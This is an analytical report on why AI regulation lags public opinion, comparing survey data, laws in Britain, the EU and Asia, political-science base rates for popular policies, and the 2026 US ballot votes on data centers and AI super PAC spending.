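The averages for Britain, the United States and Germany are within a quarter of a point of each other. Individuals within each country differ far more, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 1.5 points. The Chinese average is less comparable because Chinese respondents also rated every later proposal higher than people elsewhere did. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to a different style of answering.

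The experiment was a conjoint, in which respondents choose between packages whose features the researchers vary at random, which lets them separate the effect of each feature from the rest. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

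A proposal that aimed at safety was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one that aimed at innovation. Preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong. The 12 points somewhat understate the preference for safety, because in three of every seven pairs both proposals had the same aim, so people could not choose between aims. When a safety proposal faced an innovation proposal, safety must have won about 60% of the time.

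That is much less lopsided than the 80% to 9% that Gallup found when it asked Americans to choose between safety rules and speed. Inattention explains little of the difference. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but those who passed had only slightly stronger preferences. A more likely explanation is that the choice was milder. Both proposals in each pair were regulations, and even the less popular features got average ratings above the midpoint, so people who chose "innovation" were still choosing regulation.

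Britons, Germans and Americans had the strongest preference for safety. Indians and Chinese had the weakest, and the Chinese result was not statistically significant. Brazilians slightly preferred that technology firms write the rules. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the EU's approach is closest to what citizens want and the American approach is furthest from it, even for Americans. The ranking is convincing, but the differences in support are modest. Together, the three effects would give the most popular of the eight possible packages a win in roughly 59% of its contests and the least popular a win in roughly 41%.

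About a quarter of respondents answered three factual questions about AI correctly. They supported regulation more than the others did but preferred safety to innovation by about the same margin. Well-off professionals with higher education preferred safety by 8.5 points less than people with none of those advantages. If legislators and officials resemble these professionals, they may share the public's concern only weakly. Such a gap between elites and the public could help explain why governments in general lag behind opinion. It can't explain why only some have legislated unless the gap is wider in some countries, which the study did not test.

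### Britain's missing bill

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government decided to leave AI to existing regulators rather than pass a new law. Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, as Parker (2025) recalls in *Great (public) expectations*. Labour won a majority of more than 150 seats that July, and its government announced the same month that it would seek to legislate, but no bill appeared. BGR, a technology news site, noted in its report on the ControlAI poll that the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, now favored using AI for growth.

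By the autumn of 2026, after the September alarm about AI and with Andy Burnham as prime minister, ministers sounded more urgent. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a parliamentary committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)). In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, he promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but added that no single country could deal with the challenges of AI alone (Narayan (2026)). Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government divided over how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

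The government did then propose one concrete measure. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government might use a bill on the cyber security of essential services, already in the House of Lords, to get near misses and loss-of-control risks reported. A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents, whose details it would have to set in secondary legislation after consulting industry (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based.

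The clause would still not amount to a law on frontier AI. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the British framework, including no power to demand access to models, no mandatory incident reporting, no independent verification of safety claims and no power to halt a release. The AI Security Institute employs more than 100 technical specialists and tests leading models before release, but only with the companies' permission.

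In early December the UK government put an international agreement ahead of a domestic law, and it hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to secure that agreement (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected both a frontier AI law and a legal duty of independent testing before release (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026).

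While British support for AI regulation rose by ten points and then stayed high, the government's position changed from no AI law to a promised law, then back to no law for now.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT and well before pollsters recorded majorities worried about the pace of AI. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk, banning a few, such as government social scoring, and putting heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit. It barely covered general-purpose models, which can write an essay or a computer program on request. The EU's two lawmaking bodies, the Council of national governments and the elected Parliament, added a chapter on these models (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025)). Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

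Every provider of a general-purpose model must now document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Their providers must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
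- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and attack.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company with revenue of €10 billion, the largest fine is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

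The Act still falls short of what the 87% in ControlAI's poll presumably wanted. Companies do the evaluations themselves and need no license before release. The Commission hasn't yet asked the European standards bodies for technical standards on general-purpose models. It refers companies to a voluntary code of practice instead, but following the code does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following a formal standard would.

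In June 2026 the EU finished adopting the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that delays the rest of the Act (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). Duties for most high-risk uses moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as machinery moved from August 2027 to August 2028, partly because the standards bodies had missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. The Omnibus also lightened the duties of smaller organizations, but it added bans on AI that makes intimate deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material (ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, complains that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU only gave itself more time.

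The Omnibus kept the duties for the most capable models, so the part of the Act most relevant to worries about advanced AI was the part that took effect on schedule.

### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it promotes the industry. It also requires companies to label AI-generated content and to manage the risks of "high-impact" uses such as health care and lending. For models above a computing threshold, which the government set at 10²⁶ operations, companies must also assess and reduce risks over the model's life. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. The law is close to symbolic as a constraint on a large developer, but neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a national statute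 that covers advanced models.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with the government, but it imposes no penalties on those that don't.

China's rules are binding and older. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must follow rules on training data and content, and services able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The aim is largely political control over what the systems write, so the rules poorly match what German or American respondents mean by safety.

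### Opinion set against law

| Place | Opinion | Law on advanced models, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 out of 7 that AI requires regulation (Lundgren and Tallberg) | None; a clause on AI incidents is attached to a cyber security bill |
| European Union | 5.30 in Germany (Lundgren and Tallberg) | Binding since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| United States | 5.40 (Lundgren and Tallberg); about half more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | No federal law; state laws on transparency and incident reporting |
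| South Korea | 16% more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | Binding since January 2026, with very small fines on hold |
| Japan | About half have heard a lot about AI (Pew Research Center) | A statute without penalties |
| China | 5.59, probably inflated (Lundgren and Tallberg) | Binding since August 2023, mainly on content |

Public opinion doesn't predict AI law in these countries. The least worried public in Pew's survey has a national statute, while one of the most worried has no federal statute. Of three publics with nearly identical views on regulation, one has a strict law, one has a patchwork of state laws, and one has neither.

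The German figure may be too low, because people who already have a law may feel less need to agree that AI "requires regulation". If so, Germans would have scored higher without the Act, and the similarity with Britain is partly a result of it. But the bias would have to be large to matter, and it would make it even harder to explain why Britain, where support is now higher, has no law.

### Why the laws differ

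Timing explains a good deal of the difference between these countries. The EU already had a bill in progress when ChatGPT made AI front-page news, so members of the European Parliament could add new duties to it instead of starting from nothing. South Korean legislators had also introduced AI bills by 2021, but Britain and the United States had no comparable bill under way. In October 2026 the British government did something similar to the EU on a smaller scale, responding to a month of alarm by amending a cyber security bill that was already in the Lords. It is some comfort to people who want to raise awareness that a surge of attention changed a legal text within months in both the EU and Britain, but in each case officials had already begun the law for other reasons.

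The power to propose laws matters too. Only the European Commission can formally propose EU legislation, and its members don't face voters directly, so it could act in 2021 without any public demand. In Britain, ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, got an AI regulation bill through the Lords in 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the election. Britain has almost none of the obstacles described for Congress. It has no filibuster or presidential veto, and since 2024 the governing party has had a majority large enough to pass almost anything it likes. Britain therefore has no AI law because the cabinet has not wanted one enough.

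Party control is a weaker explanation. Britain had no frontier AI law under a Conservative prime minister and still has none after two Labour ones, although Labour had promised one. Ursula von der Leyen was president of the European Commission both when it proposed the Act and when it proposed the delays.

The size of a country's AI industry doesn't explain much about how it regulates AI, since governments can cite either having an industry or lacking one as a reason not to act. The United States has large AI companies and regulates them relatively little. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the EU's proposed duties for the underlying models with codes of conduct, at a time when the French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha hoped to compete with American rivals. The three governments failed, though Parliament and the Council did give open-source developers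 some exemptions. South Korea has several large AI developers and has passed a mild AI law. British ministers justify inaction by saying that the companies are elsewhere. The Commons committee noted that firms based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, build most of the leading models.

Pressure from abroad best explains Britain's position. Reynolds's stated fear was that the country would lose access to frontier models if it passed a law, and officials also worried that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American tools because of a new regulator, according to Guardian reporting cited in Constantin. Britain has more to lose here than the EU because the institute's early access depends on the companies' goodwill. Britain also has less bargaining power, with fewer than 70 million consumers to the EU's 450 million.

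The fear may be exaggerated. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic went on selling their models in the EU after its duties took effect in August 2025. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, argues that Parliament can set terms for any AI sold in Britain. But the EU doesn't require an outside test before release, the duty Reynolds was rejecting, so its experience doesn't show that companies would accept one. Meta also kept some models out of the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation.

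Comparing six places is not enough to distinguish between five explanations with any confidence, and some of the five work together. For example, a small market makes foreign pressure harder to resist. But British ministers, at least, did not lack information. In the days before Reynolds spoke, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm, and the prime minister had told MPs that AI had reached a tipping point. The government employs some of the best-informed evaluators of frontier models in the world, and part of its case against a law is that they might lose their access to the models as a result.

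## How often majorities get the policy they want on other issues

In the best-known American data, a policy change with 80% support took effect within four years about 43% of the time. If most policies that 70% or 80% of people support fail, the lack of AI laws needs no special explanation.

### Congruence and responsiveness

Political scientists call a policy congruent if it matches the one a majority prefers. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents*, counts a state legislator's vote as congruent if it agrees with how most voters in the district later voted on the same law in a referendum. In a study of whole policies, Matsusaka chose questions with only two possible answers, such as whether a state allows capital punishment, because one answer must then have the majority.

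Responsiveness is the degree to which policy becomes more likely as support for it rises. A working paper by Matsusaka (2025) expresses it as the slope β in the equation

policy = α + β × preference + e

where α is a constant and e covers every other influence. If politicians ignored opinion, β would be zero.

Suppose that 55%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 75% of voters in five states want a law, and only the last two states pass it. Policy is responsive, because the states with the most support acted, but it is congruent with majority opinion in only two of the five states. If all five pass the law, policy is congruent in every state but not responsive, because the states acted the same way despite their different levels of support.

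People who point to the gap between polls and law on AI are complaining about a lack of congruence. Those who hope to close the gap by raising public support are counting on responsiveness, and they could be disappointed even if the complaint is right.

### Large shifts, salient issues and coin tosses

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, identified 357 changes in opinion in American surveys from 1935 to 1979 and checked whether policy had changed too. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 22% and did not change in 33%. It matched opinion most often when the shift in opinion was large and stable and the issue was salient. Policy followed opinion more than opinion followed policy, though Page and Shapiro warned against concluding that American politics is responsive throughout.

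AI meets only some of those conditions. In YouGov's polls, support for regulating the industry rose by 15 points and then held, a large and fairly stable shift. But few voters consider the issue a high priority.

In 2012 the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared state policy with residents' opinions on 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care and law enforcement. National polls interview too few people in most states to give reliable state figures, so Lax and Phillips estimated each state's opinion with a statistical model that combined national polls with census data. States where a policy had more support were much more likely to have it. Yet policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, though more often on prominent issues.

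*Democratic deficit on salient issues* used newer data on seven health and immigration policies and confirmed the gap between public opinion and state policy, though it had narrowed somewhat. States were more likely to match policy to public opinion when the majority was large. AI safety rules have large majority support, but they are not a salient issue.

These figures probably understate how often people get what they want from government overall, because pollsters tend to ask about controversial proposals rather than routine business that nobody disputes.

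Individual legislators side with the majority of their constituents more often than policies match majority opinion. Matsusaka studied 4,192 votes by legislators on 33 laws in ten states. Citizens had petitioned to put each law on the ballot. Legislators voted with the majority of their district 66% of the time. When their own ideology conflicted with the majority's view, they followed ideology 72% of the time. Legislators in competitive districts were no more likely to vote with their constituents than those in safe ones, and heavy media coverage made no reliable difference.

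This finding weakens the case that publicity will make legislators follow voters on AI. It suggests that voters get their way mainly by electing people who already agree with them. But every law in the sample had drawn a petition drive, so none was truly obscure, and Matsusaka could not test what happens when an obscure issue becomes prominent. Lax and Phillips probably studied policies that varied more in prominence, which may be why they found that prominence helped majorities get their way.

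### What happened to 1,779 proposals

The political scientist Martin Gilens collected national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that each asked about a specific change in federal policy. For 1,779 of them, he estimated support among Americans at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income and checked whether the change took place within four years. He also recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups. Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known analysis of these data in 2014.

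Gilens and Page found that policy changes favored by a narrow majority took place about 30% of the time, and those with 80% support about 43% of the time. They attribute the low rates to a bias toward the status quo, which comes from the many stages at which a bill can fail.

By these two rates, going from a bare majority to 80% support added roughly 13 points to a proposal's chance of passing, or a little under half a point for each point of support. If AI followed the same pattern, a campaign that raised support for a safety law from 75% to 85% would improve its chance of passing by about five points, a small gain for such a successful campaign. The estimate leaves out salience, which the campaign might also raise.

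### Whose opinion counts

Gilens and Page put the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups into one statistical model. They found that affluent citizens and business groups had substantial influence on policy, while average citizens had little or none. If that is right, informing the general public about AI would do almost nothing to change policy unless the message also reached affluent citizens and business groups.

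Bashir (2015) replied that the test tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens by a wide margin. He also found that when average and affluent Americans disagreed, each group got its way about equally often. In 2017, J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien similarly found that majorities of the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the 1,779 proposals, and that the rich got their way on 53% of the 185 where they disagreed.

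Gilens disputed Bashir's simulations in a 2016 note. He and Page also argued more generally that average citizens can get the policies they want without having influence. If the middle class and the affluent usually want the same thing, average citizens can get it without any politician listening to them. Gilens and Page called this "democracy by coincidence".

A newer criticism concerns how Gilens separated the groups. In part of his work he kept only the proposals on which support differed by more than 10 points between, say, the poor and the affluent. According to Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, that choice can hide the influence of the poor, in the following way:

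1. The remaining proposals fall into two piles, those that the affluent liked more and those that the poor liked more.
2. Within each pile, proposals with more support among the poor passed more often.
3. The pile that the affluent liked more had a higher success rate overall, and by construction it tends to contain the proposals with less support from the poor.
4. When Gilens analyzed both piles together, the difference between them offset the upward slope within each, so the poor seemed to have no influence.

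Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Enns shows that the same method would also make women, Democrats and independents appear to have had no influence on federal policy for two decades, which is hard to believe.

The preferences of middle-income and affluent people correlate at 0.94 in these data, so no analysis can reliably tell which group politicians were following, and Enns doesn't claim to have proved that they listen to everyone equally. When he simulated a government that ignored the poor completely, his corrected method still showed the poor having influence. The data are better suited to comparing the public as a whole with interest groups. Policy followed both, and the estimate for the public (3.11) was higher than for business groups (2.37), but the difference was not statistically significant.

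In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires”* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman pressed Enns on one remaining difference. Among proposals with the same level of support, those that the affluent like more than the poor do are still more likely to pass. Enns doubts that this benefits the affluent. In 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor favored cutting Medicare by $700 million, and a better chance of passage did not benefit the 83% of the affluent who did not favor the cut.

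Gilens's "affluent" are people at the 90th percentile of family income, not the owners of AI companies. That income was about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns says two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. He suspects that billionaires and the largest corporations may have undue influence, but the surveys cannot test this. That question matters most for AI, where a handful of very rich companies have the most to lose from a law. The dispute is about whose opinion moved policy, so it doesn't change the finding that 43% of popular proposals took effect.

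### Demand that falls once government meets it

A poll majority can also shrink after a law passes. In Wlezien's thermostatic model, the public asks for less of a policy as government supplies more of it, much as a thermostat calls for less heat when a room warms up. If P* is the amount of policy people want and P the amount they have, then the demand for more is

R = P* − P

When government does more on an issue, public demand for further action falls, even if nobody has changed their mind about the ideal policy. *Policy Representation* (Soroka and Wlezien 2012) reports that the public responds to policy change in many areas and several countries. It argues that this response gives politicians the incentive and the information to follow opinion.

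Annenberg's question about whether government has done enough to regulate AI measures R. The 68% who said "too little" show that most people want more regulation, but the question doesn't measure how much more. Someone who wants companies to publish safety plans would give the same answer as someone who wants a ban on superintelligence. If Congress required only the plans, the first person would be satisfied, and the majority for more regulation might disappear even if safety advocates still thought the law far too weak.

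The model also offers a way to check whether people follow AI policy. Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order in January 2025 lowered P, so demand for regulation should have risen. But YouGov's figure was almost the same in August 2025 as in September 2024. The polls could have missed a rise of a few points, but it is more likely that most people never heard of the order or its revocation. Voters who are aware of AI's dangers but don't know what their government is doing about them cannot reward or punish anyone for it.

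### The case of gun background checks

Even a large majority can wait many years for a policy it wants. Since 1994, federal law has required licensed gun dealers to run background checks on buyers, but it exempts most private sellers. Polls have regularly found that more than 80% of Americans favor extending the checks. In April 2013, four months after the mass shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, 54 senators voted to extend them to gun shows and online sales, six short of the 60 needed. The House passed broader bills in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate voted on neither. In June 2022, a month after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed a gun law that mainly tightened checks on buyers under 21 and left most private sales exempt.

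Americans clearly knew about gun violence, and there had been events to alarm them. A common explanation for the lack of federal action on background checks is that opponents of gun control care more intensely about the issue than supporters and are more willing to vote on it. The case is not necessarily typical, since many popular measures pass, but it shows that the federal government can fail to act for decades despite public awareness and lasting support.

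Support for background checks was also weaker than the polls suggested. In 2016, only 48% of Maine voters backed a referendum to require them for private gun sales, and a similar measure in Nevada passed that day with just over 50%. Matsusaka notes that early polls on ballot measures do not reliably predict the final vote. He prefers referendum results because voters in a referendum have heard a campaign and know that their votes will decide the law. Some of the 80% who back AI safety rules might also change their minds after a well-funded campaign against the rules.

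### Applying the base rate to AI

Suppose five AI measures, each with about 80% support, each had a 43% chance of taking effect within four years. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that none would take effect would be 0.57⁵, or about 6%. Five failures would then suggest that something unusual was blocking AI laws. If instead either all five or none would take effect, the chance of five failures would be 57%, which is more likely than not.

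AI measures are much closer to passing or failing together. The FRONTIER Act combines several of them, so House leaders could block all of those by not scheduling a vote on it. Separate bills would still face the same Senate rules and the same president. If the five measures amounted to two independent attempts, the chance of getting none of them would be 0.57², or 32%.

The four years are also not over. For a measure that pollsters first asked about in August 2023, they end in August 2027. The table shows how likely it is that nothing would have happened yet, assuming the same chance of success every year, about 13%.

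| Time since the poll | One measure, or five that stand or fall together | Five independent measures |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 87% | 50% |
| Two years | 75% | 25% |
| August 2023 to December 2026 | 63% | 10% |
| Four years | 57% | 6% |

Many of the polls on specific federal measures date from 2025 and 2026, so the first two rows are often the most relevant. In practice, the yearly chance varies, and it may be higher just after a surge of public attention.

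Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI laws are on the normal course and that some special barrier makes them impossible. The absence of any law between August 2023 and December 2026 should raise that person's belief in a barrier from 50% to about 62% if the measures pass or fail together, or to about 91% if they are independent. The measures mostly do pass or fail together, so the weaker conclusion is better.

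The 43% might also be too high for AI. Support for several measures is nearer 60% than 80%, and the rate for narrow majorities was about 30%. At that rate, the chance that none of five measures would take effect in four years is 17% if they are independent and 70% if they all succeed or fail together. Organized opposition lowers the odds further. Gilens and Page estimated that a change took place only about 16% of the time when five interest groups strongly opposed it and none favored it. At that rate, the chance of no success is 42% for independent measures and 84% for linked ones. Interest groups are divided on AI laws, however. Advocacy groups support them, and part of the industry accepts some of them.

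In another respect, the count understates how often majorities got their way on AI. Gilens's proposals included some that a president can largely carry out alone, such as supplying weapons to China. By that standard, a proposal polled in August 2023 to make AI companies report their safety tests would probably have counted as a success, because Biden ordered them to do so that October. Trump revoked the order fifteen months later, but that would not necessarily have changed the score. The federal record on AI therefore includes a popular policy that took effect but did not last, and a study of adoption alone would miss the revocation.

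### What the base rate means for the three readings

These figures most strongly support the explanation that the gap is normal. Popular federal measures often fail to become law within three years, so the delay doesn't need an explanation specific to AI. But a normal delay isn't necessarily temporary. More than half of the changes with 80% support had not happened after four years, and supporters of wider background checks are still waiting. The measures polled in 2025 and 2026 will reach the four-year mark in 2029 and 2030. If Congress has passed none of them by then, normal delay will be a less plausible explanation, though still a possible one because the measures are linked.

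The explanation that blames low salience, weak organization or resistance from industry and party leaders is largely compatible with that one. The 43% comes from decades in which proposals on every subject faced lobbyists, filibusters and distracted voters, so the normal rate already reflects those obstacles. Showing that they hold back AI laws in particular would require evidence that AI laws face more of them than other popular proposals do. AI's low rank among voters' concerns is some evidence of this, given what Lax and Phillips found about salience. The exemption of AI companies from federal rules after 2025 is weaker evidence, because it followed a change of president, and new presidents reverse their predecessors' orders on many subjects.

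*A forum on representation and responsiveness in public policy* (Ryan, 2026) introduces a journal exchange centered on Wlezien's essay about the conditions for responsive government. One of the replies, *In a democracy, the people are supposed to get what they want*, lists three conditions that apply to politicians. They must perceive public opinion correctly, have incentives strong enough to outweigh their other interests, and be able to overcome legal and political barriers. Greater public awareness might strengthen the incentives, but it does not directly remove barriers such as a filibuster or a veto.

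The explanation that awareness is wide but too shallow is the weakest, though it isn't ruled out. Public awareness of gun violence is very deep, yet expanded background checks still failed in the Senate. More support also seems to improve a proposal's chances only modestly. But shallow awareness can explain why the AI polls might overstate demand for a law. If an opposing campaign would cut support from 80% to 55%, the relevant base rate of adoption is about 30%, and the gap between opinion and law is smaller than it looks. Deeper awareness could then keep support from falling in such a campaign. It could also raise the salience of AI, which more support alone does not do.

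## Ballot measures, candidates and industry money in the 2026 US elections

On 3 November 2026, voters in dozens of American towns and counties decided directly whether to restrict data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Legislators could not shelve or filibuster these measures, so the results come close to a natural test of what happens when a cautious majority can bypass the legislature. The test is imperfect because the votes were about data centers rather than AI in general, and few voters told pollsters that AI itself had driven their choice of candidate.

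The side that wanted to limit data centers won 40 of 41 ballot contests. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports this count from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have helped data centers.

### Two counts of the same night

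In a separate tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), Lundry counted 47 measures on the same day and 46 wins for restriction. Harwood, North Dakota, is the only exception in both counts. Most of the gap between them seems to come from Maine, where Ballotpedia lists three moratoriums (temporary bans) and Lundry lists seven. Neither source explains the difference. Lundry started from Ballotpedia's list and added information from county election offices and local reporting. Maine's secretary of state does not report local questions, so a national list could easily miss a small town.

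Ballotpedia's separate figure of 46 out of 47 covers the whole year up to 13 November. It adds six earlier votes, all of which went against data centers (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

Data centers then won a vote in December, when voters in Clarksville let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Ballotpedia counted this as two measures, so by its method the record for the year became 46 of 49. But the vote was about financing, and construction had already begun.

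### The margins

Lundry also averaged the vote for the restrictive side by type of measure:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Financial conditions on developers (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory questions, which bind nobody | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
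| Procedural rules that don't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The average for procedural rules is low in large part because of Harwood, where about three in four of the 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an outside review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could go ahead. Without Harwood the average is 57%, still well below the other averages. In Grove City, Ohio, only 55% voted to require a public vote on big developments.

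Lundry attributes this to people readily rejecting a data center they can picture but being less sure about a procedure. The words on the ballot may matter as much. The restrictive side averaged 76% in the 38 measures that used the words "data center" and 64% in the nine that did not. Perry's measure also set a condition rather than a ban, requiring developers of very large data centers to post a financial guarantee before they get certain tax breaks. Its target was obvious, and it did better than the average ban. One town's result is weak evidence, but voters may readily accept a procedure when they can see what it is for.

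That matters for AI law because the state laws on frontier developers consist almost entirely of procedures, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident. A campaign for such a law would have to remind voters of the danger it addresses. Californians' support for SB 1047 was far lower in the one poll that described the regulator and the fines but not the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent.

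### How far the results apply elsewhere

The towns that voted on data centers were not a random sample, because opponents had already organized in most of them. Citizens' petitions had put 31 of the 38 measures known by September on the ballot, according to *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026). In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February, and residents gathered enough signatures to force a vote on all four rezonings. The developer's deal reportedly fell through over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn the rezonings.

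National polls suggest that other towns would have voted the same way, if by smaller margins. Lundry reports that 76% of voters in the NBC News exit poll opposed a data center in their community, as did about three-quarters in the AP Voter Poll and 76% in the CBS News exit poll. In the CBS poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans were opposed. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* found less opposition three weeks after the election.

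The ballots also suggest that this opinion is firmer than the majority for gun background checks, which disappeared when Maine held a referendum. The restrictive side took 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes in Lundry's 47 contests, about what the exit polls would predict. That is a tiny electorate compared with the more than 100 million Americans who voted in the 2022 midterms.

### Electricity bills or fear of AI

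Lundry argues that the cost of living explains the landslides, because people can vote down a building they expect to raise their power bill but can't vote down grocery prices. This fits TrueDot's survey, which OpenAI paid for, in which more voters worried about higher electricity bills than about harms from AI. A University of Houston poll found that 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their bills.

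A Stockton University poll in New Jersey also supports this view. Voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Fear of AI itself should not depend much on where the computers are, since a model trained in Ohio can be used to replace a worker in New Jersey. The extra 25 points of local opposition must come mostly from concerns such as noise, water, land and bills.

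Others see a deeper unease behind the results. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, connects the votes to an old distrust of technology companies and to AI executives' own warnings about job losses. He also cautions against dismissing complaints about water and power as irrational. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, goes further and describes the results as voters fighting back against "tech oligarchs". Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard less about specific harms from AI than about a feeling that the world was slipping out of people's control.

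The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan heard something similar in his focus groups. Participants called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. When he explained that data centers also run services such as Netflix and GPS navigation, some replied that those already worked fine. The questions about surveillance suggest that some participants' concerns went beyond their power bills.

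The two accounts overlap more than their supporters admit. Someone who expects AI to take their job has little reason to pay more for electricity to run it, whereas a car plant of the same size would at least offer work. A survey could separate the motives by describing the same building with the same power use and varying its purpose, or by telling respondents that the developer would pay all the added costs, but the exit polls did neither.

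On the available evidence, local burdens probably account for most of the margin, and distrust of AI made people less willing to accept them. The votes are therefore weak evidence that people want companies to build advanced AI more slowly. They do show that data centers have determined opponents in both parties, and Persily saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted on restrictions. But a ban in one town may only move the data center to another.

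### Why it is easier to vote on land than on model safety

American towns control land use, and whether something may be built there is a simple enough question for a ballot. No town has comparable power over how a company tests an AI model. The United States has no national referendum, but 23 states allow citizens to put measures on the ballot, according to MultiState, a government relations firm. A state vote on AI safety is therefore possible, but it would take far more organization than a local vote.

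Data center opponents have found it much harder to get measures on state ballots than on local ones. In Clarksville, they needed only a few hundred signatures to put the bonds to a vote, and submitted 425 for each measure. An Ohio constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts needed 413,487 signatures and missed the July deadline, according to Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Its backers are now aiming for November 2027. The amendment probably did not miss the deadline for lack of public sympathy. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on construction, though that is a milder proposal.

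In Maine, Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium on data centers, and towns then voted for their own. The same opinion became law in towns but not statewide, which is strong evidence that the route from opinion to law matters. Awareness mattered too. Most Americans were barely paying attention to data centers in December 2025, and the landslides came less than a year later. The towns could act on that new awareness quickly because they needed only a majority of voters.

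### Two networks of AI money

Companies and their investors, meanwhile, tried to influence who would sit in Congress, mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker by the writer Molly White cited in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

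The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The network started in August 2025 with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the election.

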